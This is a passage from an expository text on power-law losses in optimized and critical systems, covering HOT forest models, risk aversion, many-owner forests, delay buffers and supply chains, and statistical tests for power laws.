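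Investigators can learn from where a large failure starts in a HOT system, but they can learn little from this in an SOC system. In a managed forest, for example, a large fire may have started in a large stand that the forester left unprotected because sparks there were rare, and the forester may have accepted the risk of that loss. The fire may instead have crossed a firebreak through a flaw, which the forester can repair. If large fires keep starting where sparks were expected to be rare, the spark distribution has probably changed, and the forester needs to move the firebreaks.

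## Deriving the power law of an optimized system, and the assumptions it needs

The distribution of fire sizes in Carlson and Doyle's optimized forests has a power-law tail, but a grid of trees has too many details to show which assumptions produce it. *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* (Doyle and Carlson, 2000) leaves out the grid. It sorts disturbances into classes, from common to rare, and divides a fixed amount of protection among them. This probability-loss-resource (PLR) model is simple enough to solve by hand.

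### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a disturbance of class i has probability pᵢ, the designer spends an amount rᵢ of protection on that class, and the loss is lᵢ. The designer wants the lowest average loss,

p₁l₁ + p₂l₂ + p₃l₃ + …,

but the amounts rᵢ have to add up to a fixed budget R. Protection limits losses according to the rule

l = r^(−d),

where d is the number of dimensions of whatever the barriers divide. On a line (d = 1), twice as many cuts make each segment half as long. On a map (d = 2), twice as many firebreaks in each direction halve both sides of every block, so a fire burns a quarter of the area. Doyle and Carlson's full rule also subtracts a constant, which brings the loss to zero under complete protection, but this matters only for the smallest losses.

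The best division follows from asking what a little more protection would save. A small extra amount spent on class i lowers the average loss by

d × pᵢ × rᵢ^(−(d+1))

per unit spent. If this saving were larger for one class than for another, the designer could lower the average loss by moving some of the budget to it. At the optimum the saving is therefore equal for all classes, which means that r^(d+1) is proportional to p:

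r ∝ p^(1/(1+d)).

Putting this into the rule for losses gives l ∝ p^(−d/(1+d)), or

p ∝ l^(−(1+1/d)).

If one class is 1,000 times rarer than another, its loss is about 32 times as large in one dimension and 100 times as large in two.

Optimizing under a budget does not always lead to a power law; in the PLR model, the power law depends on how quickly extra protection reduces losses. Doyle and Carlson built the model as a generalization of data compression, a problem Claude Shannon solved in 1948. In data compression, the loss is the length of a symbol's code word, and the resource is the supply of possible code words. In a binary code, a word of l bits uses up a share r = 2^(−l) of the supply, because no other word may begin with the same bits. The loss is therefore l = −log₂ r instead of a power of r. The best code sets r equal to the symbol's probability p, so a symbol 1,000 times rarer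 than another gets a code word only about 10 bits longer. Probability then falls exponentially with length, and there is no heavy tail.

### Three classes of disturbance

When d = 1, the budget is 1, and three classes have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the best amount of protection for each class is proportional to the square root of its probability.

| Class | Probability | Protection | Loss | Contribution to average loss | Loss under equal protection |
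|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0.703 | 1.42 | 1.279 | 3 |
| Occasional | 0.09 | 0.222 | 4.50 | 0.405 | 3 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.074 | 13.49 | 0.135 | 3 |
| Average | | | 1.82 | | 3 |

Optimization cuts the average loss from 3 to 1.82 but raises the worst loss from 3 to 13.49. Under equal protection, an extra unit of protection for the common class would reduce the average loss 90 times as much as one for the rare class, so a designer who cares only about the average has a strong reason to shift protection to the common class. At the optimum, each class's share of the average loss equals its share of the protection, so the common class receives 70% of the protection and still causes 70% of the average loss.

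The example also shows the second kind of fragility, hypersensitivity. If all three classes become equally likely, the optimized design loses 6.47 on average, more than twice as much as equal protection, which still loses 3. The optimized design remains better until the true probabilities have moved about a quarter of the way towards equality, to roughly 0.76, 0.15 and 0.09. At that point the rarest class is nine times as common as the designer assumed.

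Doyle and Carlson point out that underestimating a small probability does the most harm, because the designer has given that class of events almost no protection. In the worst case, the extra loss is about as large as the largest loss. A designer who can keep moving protection as the probabilities change is less exposed. Marković and Gros note that a system can stay close to its optimum in a changing environment if it adapts continually and the changes are slow.

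### From classes of disturbance to a distribution of losses

The relation p ∝ l^(−(1+1/d)) gives the probability of each class, but the cumulative exponent α also depends on the number of classes at each size.

Doyle and Carlson treat p as a density and add it up, which gives

α = 1/d.

This step requires classes whose sizes are closely and evenly spaced, so that there are ten times as many classes with losses between 10 and 100 as between 1 and 10. The three classes in the example don't meet this requirement. A loss of at least 4.50 has a probability of 0.10, and a loss of at least 13.49 has a probability of 0.01. The size triples while the probability falls tenfold, so α is about 2.1 instead of 1. Each class is about ten times rarer than the one before it, so the rarer classes add almost nothing to the sum.

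A different derivation puts the map back and gets a different exponent. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, treat the forest as a continuous surface on which the forester can choose the size s of the stand around every point. In two dimensions the perimeter of a stand grows as the square root of its area, so the firebreak needed per unit of area falls as s^(−1/2). Where the spark density is p, the forester therefore minimizes

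p × s + 2k × s^(−1/2),

where k depends on the price of firebreaks and the shape of the stands. The first term is the expected loss to fire and the second is the cost of firebreaks. The minimum is at p = k × s^(−3/2), and in d dimensions p is proportional to s^(−(1+1/d)). This is the same relation as in the PLR model.

The remaining step is to count the land at each spark density. Suppose sparks follow a Gaussian distribution around one point. Lines of equal spark density are then ellipses, and each tenfold fall in density adds a ring of the same area. A ring with the same area and a tenth of the spark density receives a tenth of the sparks, so the chance that a spark lands where the density is p or lower is proportional to p itself. The stands there have size s or more, so the chance of a fire that large is also proportional to p, and

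α = 1 + 1/d,

or 1.5 in two dimensions.

Newman and colleagues checked the result by greedy planting on a line of 10,000 cells with exponential sparks and on a 128-by-128 grid with Gaussian sparks. The slopes agreed well with the predicted values of 2 for the line and 1.5 for the grid. Carlson and Doyle's earlier two-dimensional simulations had given a slope of about 1. Newman and colleagues could not identify the reason for the difference, but suggested that those simulations may have produced too few data points.

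### Dense and sparse protection

The two exponents differ by one in every dimension, which is a large difference for anyone estimating risk.

| Dimensions | α = 1/d | Share of events that are also 100 times larger | α = 1 + 1/d | Share of events that are also 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.33 | about 1 in 5 | 1.33 | about 1 in 460 |

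Without an upper limit on losses, the average would be finite only with α = 1 + 1/d.

Manning, Carlson and Doyle (2005), in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, reconcile the two results with a third model, in which both exponents appear. In this cuts model, the forest is a line, and sparks become exponentially rarer with distance from one end. The designer makes a fixed number of cuts, and a fire burns everything between the cuts on either side of it. Take as the unit of length the distance over which the spark density falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. If one segment has length l, the next one out should have length

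e^l − 1.

This formula minimizes a quantity slightly different from the ordinary average loss, which Manning and colleagues chose because it makes the equations solvable. They prove that minimizing the ordinary average loss gives the same segments when these are very short or very long.

Near the end where sparks are common, the cuts are close together. A segment of length 0.1 has an outer neighbour of length 0.105, which is about 5% longer. The chance that a spark lands in the neighbour or beyond it is about 10% lower than the chance that it lands in the first segment or beyond. In percentage terms, the probability falls twice as fast as the size grows, so α = 2, as in the continuum model. That model assumes that stand size changes smoothly from point to point, which is a fair description when neighbouring segments are almost equal.

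Far from that end, the cuts are sparse and neighbouring segments differ greatly in length. For example, a segment of length 10 has a neighbour of length 22,000. From the first to the second, size grows about 2,200-fold and probability falls about 22,000-fold, so α between them is about 1.3. For longer segments, the two factors are closer still on a logarithmic scale, and α approaches 1, the PLR value.

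Any one forest has very few segments in this sparse regime, because each is so much longer than the last. Manning and colleagues fill the gaps by combining the losses from many forests with slightly different total lengths, and the combined record follows α = 1. They suggest that real records are also mixtures, since a database of fires or web downloads covers many separate forests or websites. They leave a full analysis of such mixtures to later work. The cuts model shows both exponents only in one dimension.

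In 2005, Manning and colleagues knew of no data that clearly followed α = 1 + 1/d, whereas α = 1/d had matched records of web traffic, power outages and forest fires. They think this may be because people seldom record the small losses that occur where protection is dense. This is plausible, but HOT then has two candidate exponents for the same kind of system. Without independent evidence of how dense the protection is, a match with one exponent supports the theory less than it would if the theory allowed only that one.

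The effect of dimension is a firmer prediction, because α falls as d rises in both derivations. Doyle and Carlson stress that in critical systems α rises with d. In sandpiles, for example, α is close to zero on a two-dimensional grid and 0.5 in the branching model, which describes high dimensions.

### Whether the power law is only an input

Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Re-inventing Willis*, a review of repeatedly rediscovered explanations of power laws, object that Carlson and Doyle had to assume three power laws to derive one. The first is that the loss from a failure grows as a power of its size. The second is that the resources needed to confine a failure to a given size are also a power of that size. The third is that the number of sites with a given probability of failure is a power of that probability. Carlson and Doyle let the probability fall steadily along a coordinate, which Simkin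 and Roychowdhury consider senseless for a forest or any other real system. They propose reading the coordinate as a ranking of sites from most to least dangerous. If the probability falls exponentially with rank, the number of sites with a probability near p is proportional to 1/p, which is the third power law.

The third point is the weakest. The 1/p means that each tenfold fall in spark density covers the same amount of land, as it does in the equal rings around a Gaussian peak. Carlson and Doyle had chosen Gaussian sparks so that the heavy tail could not come from the sparks. The derivation by Newman and colleagues uses only the amount of land at each spark density, so sparks need not decline steadily across a map. The dangerous places could be scattered around many roads and campsites, as long as the spark density changes little within a stand.

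Simkin and Roychowdhury end by withdrawing the third point. They show that the tail is a power law whenever the number of sites with a probability near p approaches a constant above zero as p approaches zero. But the exponent is then twice as large. In two dimensions α is 3 instead of 1.5, which makes very large losses far rarer. The spark distribution therefore helps determine the exponent, even though a power law does not require a 1/p distribution of sites.

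The same dependence appears in the other models. For Gaussian sparks in two dimensions or exponential sparks in one, Newman and colleagues obtain an exact power law. Other distributions with exponential tails add a slowly varying logarithmic factor. If the spark distribution is itself a power law, the resulting exponent depends on the exponent of that distribution. In the cuts model, a spark density that falls as the inverse cube of distance changes α from 2 to 4/3 where cuts are dense but leaves it at 1 where they are sparse.

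Some spark distributions give no heavy tail, and Marković and Gros mention two examples, uniform sparks and sparks confined to a small region. Optimization can produce a wide range of losses only if the probabilities of the disturbances vary even more widely. In a two-dimensional forest, the best stands vary 1,000-fold in size only if the spark density varies about 32,000-fold.

The first two assumptions affect the result, since a logarithmic rule for losses, as in Shannon's case, removes the heavy tail. For a forest, they follow from geometry, because the timber lost is proportional to the area burned and the length of firebreak depends on the perimeters of the stands. The objection is stronger for systems without an obvious geometry. Doyle and Carlson treat an early website as a one-dimensional document cut into a chain of linked files, which gives l = 1/r and α = 1. If every file in a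 region links to every other, the number of links grows as the square of the number of files. The loss then falls only as r^(−1/2), and α becomes 2. Someone who chooses between such descriptions after seeing the data can fit a range of exponents, so the rule for losses needs evidence independent of the loss data.

### Scarcity and independence

The derivation also assumes that protection is scarce, which is not true on a very large lattice. A firebreak one cell wide across an N-by-N grid uses only 1/N of the land. On a grid with a million cells on each side, firebreaks every 1,000 cells would take up about 0.2% of the land, and no fire could burn more than a millionth of the forest. The yield would be about 0.998 wherever the sparks landed, so placing the firebreaks well would gain almost nothing. Manning and colleagues call this a pathology of the lattice model. Real firebreaks cost money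 to cut and maintain, so the later models either limit the total amount of protection or include its cost separately. According to Manning and colleagues, preliminary calculations suggest that the choice between the two makes little difference to the exponent.

The PLR model also assumes that disturbances are independent and that protecting against one class of disturbance does not change the probability of any other. Doyle and Carlson admit this is doubtful for websites, where dividing a document differently may change which parts people read. They also acknowledge that nobody had optimized the web of 1995, or the forests in their data, as a whole. They argue that data pooled from many sites can still match the model if the sites' departures from the optimum are roughly uncorrelated.

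### Risk aversion

All three models minimize the average loss, so ten one-hectare fires count the same as one ten-hectare fire. Newman and colleagues argue that this indifference to risk is dangerous even if the firebreaks are perfect and the sparks never change. They compare it to gambling, where a player who maximizes the expected return is certain to be ruined eventually but can avoid ruin by accepting a lower return.

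Their alternative is constrained optimization with limited deviations, or COLD. The forester maximizes the average of

u(s) = (1 − s)^b / b,

where s is the share of the forest that burns and b is a risk parameter. At b = 1 this is the same as minimizing the average loss. Below 1, each additional hectare lost in the same fire matters more than the one before, and below 0 the loss of the whole forest is infinitely bad. The best stands then satisfy

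p × s^(1+1/d) × (1 − s)^(b−1) = constant.

The last factor is close to 1 for small stands, so small fires follow the same power law as before. The factor grows quickly for large stands. For a stand that covers half the forest, it is 16 at b = −3 and 64 at b = −5, so a stand of that size is justified only if sparks there are 16 or 64 times rarer, respectively, than the HOT rule requires. The probability of a fire falls to zero as its size approaches the whole forest, and at b = −5 the power law holds over only about the lowest 20% of the range of sizes.

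Newman and colleagues measured the cost on the 128-by-128 lattice with Gaussian sparks.

| Risk parameter b | Mean yield | Land lost to fires and firebreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (HOT) | 0.904 | 0.096 |
| −3 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| −5 | 0.888 | 0.112 |

A forester who sells the timber gives up less than 2% of the yield even at b = −5, a small sacrifice for ruling out the loss of the entire forest. This increases the forest's existing losses by about 4% at b = −3 and 17% at b = −5. Newman and colleagues caution that the sacrifice could be larger elsewhere, for example if firebreaks are expensive or in PLR models.

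In the three-class example of a PLR model, minimizing the average squared loss instead of the average loss changes the three losses to 1.69, 3.64 and 7.56. The worst loss falls by 44%, and the average rises by about 6%, from 1.82 to 1.92. A squared penalty makes the tail thinner without cutting it off. In the version of the continuum model that Marković and Gros describe, it raises α from 1 + 1/d to 2 + 1/d. Cutting off the tail requires a penalty that increases without limit as the loss approaches the whole system, as COLD's does when b is negative.

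Heavy-tailed losses in an optimized system depend on both scarce protection and a designer who is indifferent to risk. Newman and colleagues expect people to prefer COLD designs because people are usually risk-averse, but suggest that blind evolution might simply maximize yield. They add that natural selection could still favour COLD designs over long periods, because these designs survive rare events better.

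Risk aversion may also reduce hypersensitivity, but this is less certain. Newman and colleagues conjecture that it does, and note that Carlson and Doyle made a similar conjecture. They reason that the largest stands in a COLD forest are smaller, so less burns if a gap in a firebreak joins two of them or if sparks begin to land where they used to be rare. They did not test this on the lattice. The three-class example is consistent with the part about changed sparks. If all the classes become equally likely, the squared-loss design loses 4.29 on average, compared with 6.47 for the design that minimizes the average loss and 3 for equal protection. The example has no firebreaks that could fail, so it provides no evidence about flaws. A COLD forester has to take some protection away from the places where sparks are common, so the stands there become larger. A gap between two of those stands could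 then do more damage than in a HOT forest, and would do so more often than a gap where sparks are rare. Control theory sets hard limits on what feedback can achieve, but these models set no minimum fragility for a given yield.

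## Systems optimized by many separate parties

The forest models described so far have either one forester, who weighs every possible fire, or none. In most economies and infrastructures, many parties make the decisions. Internet providers each design their own networks, and utilities, customers and regulators all shape the power grid in their own interests. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) therefore divides Carlson and Doyle's forest among separate owners.

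### A forest with many owners

The model uses a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into equal square plots with one owner each. The number of owners ranges from 1 to 16,384 (one per cell). Spark locations follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the top-left corner. Each owner tries to maximize the expected number of surviving trees on their own plot, minus a fixed planting cost per tree. The simulation starts with bare ground, and the owners replant repeatedly, each taking the others' current trees as given. The outcome approximates a Nash equilibrium, in which no owner could gain by changing only their own plot. With one owner, the model is the same as HOT.

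Whether a tree is planted can depend on who owns the land. Suppose sparks are equally likely everywhere on a line of 10,000 cells, and planting costs half the value of a surviving tree. One person owns a single empty cell with 1,000 trees on each side. A tree there would join the two stands and burn after 20% of sparks, so planting would earn the owner 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 times the value of a surviving tree. Planting would also raise the neighbours' average loss from 200 trees per spark to 400. The cell's owner would plant the tree, whereas a single owner of the whole line would leave the cell empty.

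The formulas of Vorobeychik and colleagues imply that a single owner of this line would leave a gap after about every 70 trees. If every cell had a different owner, the stands would be about 2,500 to 5,000 trees long. At 2,500, the owners together would earn about half of what the single owner would. At 5,000, they would earn nothing, because each tree would have an even chance of burning, which cancels out the gain from planting it.

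On the square grid, the outcome depends on how much of a plot its owner must give up for protection. The table shows what happens when planting is free.

| Owners | Plot size in cells | Share of the plot used by a firebreak along one side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 × 128 | 0.8% | Firebreaks are concentrated where sparks are common, and the yield is highest |
| 16 | 32 × 32 | 3% | Firebreaks are spread almost evenly, and the yield is still close to the best |
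| 1,024 | 4 × 4 | 25% | Density is no higher than under a single owner |
| 4,096 | 2 × 2 | 50% | Few firebreaks remain outside the dangerous corner, and the yield is close to zero |
| 16,384 | 1 × 1 | 100% | Trees fill every cell, and any spark burns the whole forest |

In the simulations, density falls at first as the number of owners rises, although one would expect it to increase because no owner counts the damage to neighbours. A single owner puts most of the firebreaks in the dangerous corner. When four people own the forest, only one of them controls that corner, and the other three build firebreaks against fires from neighbouring plots. This protection uses little land, since a firebreak along one side of a 64-by-64 plot takes up less than 2% of it. Neighbours even end up building firebreaks that run across several plots, although each owner acts only in their own interest.

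As the number of owners grows, each plot gets smaller and has more boundary relative to its area, so a protective firebreak takes up a larger share of it. When plots are 2-by-2, only owners close to the corner find a firebreak worthwhile. Tree density then rises above the level a single owner would choose, and the yield collapses. The collapse is less severe when owners must pay to plant.

The duplicated firebreaks give the landscape some features of SOC. Vorobeychik and colleagues divide the share of sparks that land on empty cells by the share of cells that are empty. This ratio is far above 1 for a single owner, who leaves cells empty where sparks are common. As the number of owners grows, the ratio falls towards 1, the value for randomly placed gaps, because each owner protects only their own plot. It jumps back up at 4,096 owners, when few firebreaks remain outside the corner.

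A layout that depends little on where sparks fall also suffers less when their distribution shifts. When Vorobeychik and colleagues moved the centre of the spark distribution to random places, forests with 16 to 1,024 owners were much less fragile than the single owner's forest. With fewer than 256 owners, the forest also stayed close to its best performance in many settings. Dividing the forest among a moderate number of owners therefore had much the same effect as cutting it into nine equal blocks, without anyone planning it.

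The resemblance to SOC is only partial. Large fires become more common as the number of owners grows, but fire sizes follow a rough power law only when there are few owners. When planting is free and every cell has its own owner, selfish planting fills the forest, raising its density far above the critical point, and nothing in the model brings the density back down.

### Efficiency as a force toward the critical point

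Bouchaud argues that the pursuit of efficiency tends to push complex systems to the critical point. Safety margins cost money, and trimming them does little visible harm while a system is comfortably stable, so competing firms keep trimming until a major breakdown occurs. Regulators then restore the margins, but as people forget the breakdown, firms start trimming again. The economist Hyman Minsky explained recurring financial crises this way. In *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, Bouchaud (2026) applies the same reasoning to inventories, train timetables, airline schedules and bank capital.

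In *Critical fragility in socio-technical systems*, Moran, Pijpers and colleagues (2023) emphasize that a system can become fragile without anyone intending it. When supply chains run smoothly, each firm cuts its stocks and drops its spare suppliers to lower its own costs. If competition forces nearly all firms to do this at once, the whole production system moves to the edge of instability.

Bouchaud also gives a more mathematical reason. In many complex problems, a search that starts from an unstable arrangement stops at the first stable one it reaches, which lies at the boundary of the stable region. In a model ecosystem, for example, species die out until the remaining ones can just coexist. A small change in the fitness of one species may then cause further extinctions.

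### Schedules with shrinking buffers

Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues (2023), in *Timeliness criticality in complex systems*, provide a mechanism that one can calculate. A train often cannot leave until other trains have brought its crew and carriages, so timetables include a buffer, some spare time that absorbs late arrivals. In their model, each task depends on K earlier tasks, and

delay = max(worst incoming delay − B, 0) + new delay,

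where B is the buffer and the new delay is a random disturbance at that task. The model draws the K earlier tasks afresh at every step. New delays follow an exponential distribution, and their average serves as the unit of time.

To see why there is a critical buffer, suppose that delays have settled into a stable pattern, in which the chance of a delay longer than t falls as e^(−at) when t is large. The worst of K incoming delays is about K times as likely as any one of them to be very long. The buffer multiplies the chance of a long delay by e^(−aB), and the new disturbance multiplies it by 1/(1 − a). The pattern is stable only if these effects cancel:

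K × e^(−aB) / (1 − a) = 1.

When B is too small, no value of a between 0 and 1 solves this equation, and delays never settle. The smallest buffer that allows a solution is the critical buffer B_c, which satisfies

B_c × e^(1 − B_c) = 1/K,

where B_c is at least 1. It is about 2.7 for two dependencies, 4.9 for ten and 7.6 for a hundred.

If new delays average one minute and each train waits for two others, the critical buffer is 2.68 minutes. This is well above the average new delay because each train has to wait for the later of the two. With a buffer of three minutes, delays stay bounded. Below the critical buffer, the average delay grows at every step by the difference between the critical buffer and the actual one. A buffer of 2.5 minutes adds about 18 minutes over 100 steps, and a buffer of two minutes adds about 68. Just above the critical buffer, avalanches of delay occur in all sizes,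 and their size is unrelated to that of the disturbance that started them.

An operator who cuts the buffer from five minutes to four sees little harm, which makes the next cut look safe. Moran and colleagues set the buffer themselves instead of modeling such an operator, and argue that, because buffers are costly, real operators would end up close to B_c.

Martin, Moran and colleagues (2026) leave a similar gap in *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks*. They argue that firms are under pressure to cut their stocks of inputs, but acknowledge that they don't model this pressure. In their model, each firm needs every one of its inputs and holds stocks in case a supplier falls short. Below a critical level of stocks, a large economy almost surely collapses within a finite time, even though random shocks hit each firm separately. Just above that level,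 total output fluctuates far more than the separate shocks would suggest.

Even if that pressure exists, the system may not settle at the critical point. Bouchaud compares the cycle of trimming, breakdown and repair to a sandpile that passes through its critical slope. If that comparison holds, estimating the risk of a total breakdown from smaller ones would give too low a figure.

### Evidence from real systems

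Moran and colleagues also ran the delay model on real production networks and found the same kind of transition. This suggests that the critical buffer does not depend on connections being drawn at random, but the simulations do not show how close actual firms are to the transition.

*Critical fragility in socio-technical systems*, by Moran and colleagues, describes a breakdown on the Dutch railways on 3 February 2012. Winter weather caused scattered delays in the early morning, which worsened through the day until operators lost track of the situation and a significant part of the network shut down. The breakdown is consistent with the railway having drifted to a critical point, but it doesn't show that this happened, because a cascade of this kind is possible in any tightly connected timetable.

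The same paper presents Dutch economic data as a possible sign of criticality. Annual growth in GDP averaged 6.8% between 1950 and 2022, with typical fluctuations of about 4 percentage points. Moran and colleagues think the distributions of changes in GDP and imports are probably fat-tailed, but the evidence is weak. Their measure of tail weight, excess kurtosis, is zero for a bell curve and 0.33 for annual GDP, a value that 72 observations from a bell curve could easily produce by chance. Only quarterly GDP, at 2.33, is clearly above zero, and that series includes the pandemic lockdowns of 2020, a very large external shock.

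Research on French firms supports part of the mechanism. Martin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lafrogne-Joussier and co-authors, which found that firms with low inventories or few alternative suppliers lost substantially more output during the Covid-19 disruption. But inventories and alternative suppliers would also protect firms in an economy far from any critical point.

The most direct estimates concern prices. When one firm raises its prices, its customers' costs go up, and some of them raise their prices too. Bouchaud reports estimates from various countries that each price rise triggers an average of 0.88 to 0.95 further rises. In the branching model, this corresponds to average cascades of about 8 to 20 firms. He considers it an open question why these values are so high. In 2026, he still sees no "smoking gun" for this family of models, and notes that economies could also fluctuate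 chaotically without being near a critical point.

### When optimization leads to the critical point

Carlson and Doyle's forester avoids the critical point, while Bouchaud's operators drift towards it. This is partly because the forester bears the full loss from every fire. A firm that cuts its inventories keeps all the savings, but much of the damage from a stoppage falls on its customers and on their customers. The share of the damage each party bears matters more than the number of parties. A forest with dozens of owners can do almost as well as a forest with one, because the owner of a large plot can lose many trees in a fire.

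A system with a single owner can still become fragile if the owner overlooks rare losses. In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, each "hare" controlled its whole lattice but still lost the barriers that protected it against rare sparks. A rail operator who judges a timetable by last year's punctuality makes the same mistake, because a year without a collapse provides little evidence about the risk of one.

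The best density or buffer also depends on whether protection can be placed where it is most useful. A forester who can adjust only the density of a random forest does best at the critical density, while one who can place firebreaks does better at a density well above that. Bouchaud's main examples resemble the first case, since the delay model uses the same buffer for every connection. A planner who bore the losses from every delay would probably still keep the buffer some distance from its critical value, because delays grow longer and more persistent before the buffer reaches it. Optimization alone therefore doesn't explain why a schedule would end up at the critical value; operators must also ignore rare losses or pass them on to others.

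HOT and SOC merge when separate operators keep reducing a shared margin and breakdowns lead someone to restore it. Deliberate choices then provide the feedback that falling grains provide in a sandpile. If no one restores the margin, it may disappear, as it did in the forest with one owner per cell.

Bouchaud called HOT "related but different" in 2024, and in 2026 he credited Carlson and Doyle with the general lesson that efficiency and resilience may be incompatible. Their lattice model supports only part of that lesson, because the designed forest remained safer than a random one of the same density even after the sparks had shifted location.

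### Remedies

Vorobeychik and colleagues tried charging owners in the divided forest for the risk they impose on others by fining them for every tree. With one owner per cell, a small fine helped a great deal and larger ones added little. With few owners, fines were at best ineffective and sometimes lowered the total yield. A likely reason is that a flat fine discourages all trees equally, while most of the danger comes from trees that connect large stands.

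Bouchaud recommends that operators and regulators include robustness to small disturbances and rare events in whatever they optimize. This would raise costs in normal times but keep the system away from the edge of instability. The COLD forester gave up less than 2% of the yield for similar protection, but owned all the trees. A firm that penalizes only its own losses would still ignore the damage to its customers. Rules on minimum stocks or bank capital avoid this problem if regulators resist pressure to relax them after a few quiet years.

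In the model by Martin and colleagues, the fragile regime disappears if firms have enough alternative suppliers of a critical input and can switch quickly, although some extra volatility remains when stocks are low. The new suppliers have to be substitutes. In the delay model, adding a supplier of another essential part raises the critical buffer, because production then waits for the slowest of a larger group. Firms also have to arrange the alternatives in advance, because a search that begins after deliveries stop may take longer than the crisis takes to spread.

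## What the statistics of losses can and cannot reveal about their cause

An operator who wants to know why a system fails often has little evidence except a record of past losses. A power law appears as a straight line with slope −α when the share of events of at least a given size is plotted against that size on logarithmic axes. A roughly straight line does not reliably indicate a power law, nor does a power law reliably indicate criticality or optimization, although researchers have often made both inferences.

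### Lines that look straight

In *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), Clauset, Shalizi and Newman drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential distribution and a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve. All three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes.

Lognormals are especially hard to recognize because their slope can change very slowly. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the local value of α rises by about 4.6/σ² with each hundredfold increase in size. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) fits lognormal tails to outage data from five electricity distribution utilities and finds a σ of about 4 for four of them, which means α rises by only about 0.3 over a hundredfold range. A statistical comparison found too little evidence to prefer either the lognormal or the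 power law.

Fitting the line by ordinary regression adds a further error. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a power law with α = 1.5 and fitted a line to the histogram. The fit gave α = 0.39, with a stated uncertainty of only 0.05. The mean loss is three times the smallest loss at the true value of α but would be infinite at the fitted value.

### A procedure for testing power laws

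Clauset and colleagues instead estimate α by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed losses most probable. For n losses of size l₀ or more, this gives

α = n / [ln(l₁/l₀) + ln(l₂/l₀) + … + ln(lₙ/l₀)],

with a standard error of about α/√n.

The analyst also has to choose the lower cutoff l₀. A cutoff that is too low includes losses that don't follow the power law, and one that is too high discards useful data. Clauset and colleagues choose the cutoff that minimizes the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the fitted one. In their tests this worked well when the tail contained about 1,000 events or more.

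Even the best-fitting power law may fit the record poorly, so the next step is to generate perhaps 2,500 artificial records from it and repeat the whole fitting procedure on each. The p-value is the share of artificial records that lie further from their own best fit than the real record does from its own. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. A high p-value means only that the power law is plausible, and it is easy to get with a small record. In their trials, lognormal and exponential samples of 100 values or fewer usually passed the test too.

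The last step is to compare the power law with other distributions using a likelihood ratio test. The test shows which distribution makes the data more probable and whether chance could explain the difference.

Of the 24 data sets that Clauset and colleagues examined, 17 passed the goodness-of-fit test for a power law. But they found the power law convincing only for the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, and could rule out the lognormal only for the sizes of web downloads.

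| | Wildfires on US federal land | US blackouts |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the record | 203,785 | 211 |
| Estimated lower cutoff | 6,324 acres | 230,000 customers |
| Events above the cutoff | 521 | 59 |
| α | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 1.3 ± 0.3 |
| Goodness of fit, p | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Compared with a lognormal | Lognormal fits somewhat better | No clear difference |
| Compared with an exponential | Power law fits much better | No clear difference |
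| Compared with a power law with an exponential cutoff | Cutoff version fits much better | No clear difference |

The wildfire sizes fail the test for a pure power law. They would be a borderline case under the more lenient threshold of 0.05 that many researchers use, but a power law that bends downward at large sizes clearly describes them better. That result applies only to the largest quarter of one percent of the fires.

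The blackout data pass the test for a power law, but 59 events are too few for the comparison with other distributions to firmly rule out even an exponential. Newman had earlier left blackouts off his list of power laws because he thought the claims about them lacked enough evidence. The later test doesn't really contradict him, since Clauset and colleagues call the support for a power law "moderate", meaning that other distributions are also plausible.

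Marković and Gros suggest assuming a simple power law when the data can't distinguish between the candidate distributions. This is reasonable for summarizing a record but risky for extrapolating from it. Out of 50 events, a power law with α = 1 predicts 5 that are at least ten times the cutoff, and a lognormal with σ = 2, set so that the formula above also gives α = 1, predicts 4.4. But the chance that an event reaches 1,000 times the cutoff is 1 in 1,000 under the power law and about 1 in 57,000 under the lognormal.

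### How precisely a record can determine α

With 50 tail events and an estimate of α = 1, the standard error is about 0.14, so values between roughly 0.7 and 1.3 remain plausible. This excludes 0.5, the value for critical branching, and is fairly strong evidence against 1.5, the value for the continuum version of HOT on a map. But it cannot separate 1 from 0.9 or 1.2. It takes about 100 events for a difference of 0.2 to equal two standard errors, and about 400 for a difference of 0.1. No number of events would separate the PLR model in one dimension from a sandpile that repeatedly sweeps through its critical point, because both predict α = 1.

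The formula also assumes that the cutoff is known. For the 521 largest wildfires, it gives a standard error of about 0.05, but Clauset and colleagues report 0.3 because the estimate of α changes with the cutoff.

Very large records create the opposite problem. *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but not Power-Law Distributed* (2026) applies the procedure to the amounts held in unspent Bitcoin transaction outputs. The lognormal and the power law with a cutoff describe the data better than a pure power law, but with so many observations the test rejects all three. Such a rejection shows that a formula is not exact, which few people would expect of any formula for real losses. Whether the error matters depends on the use. The SALEDI paper, for instance, constructs an index of resilience from a tail slope, and argues that formal tests don't settle whether a straight line is close enough for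 that purpose.

### Many mechanisms, one exponent

Even if a long record established that α = 0.5, the mechanism would still be uncertain, because critical branching and the PLR model on a two-dimensional map both predict this value. The two mechanisms call for different remedies. The operator of a system near a critical point needs to reduce the load or the connections between parts, while the operator of a system with an optimized layout may need to move the barriers.

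Knowing the system's geometry helps a little in telling the models apart. On an ordinary flat lattice, an exponent of 0.5 would favour the PLR model, because sandpiles there have lower exponents. But a power grid has long-distance connections, which can give a sandpile the branching exponent of 0.5 too.

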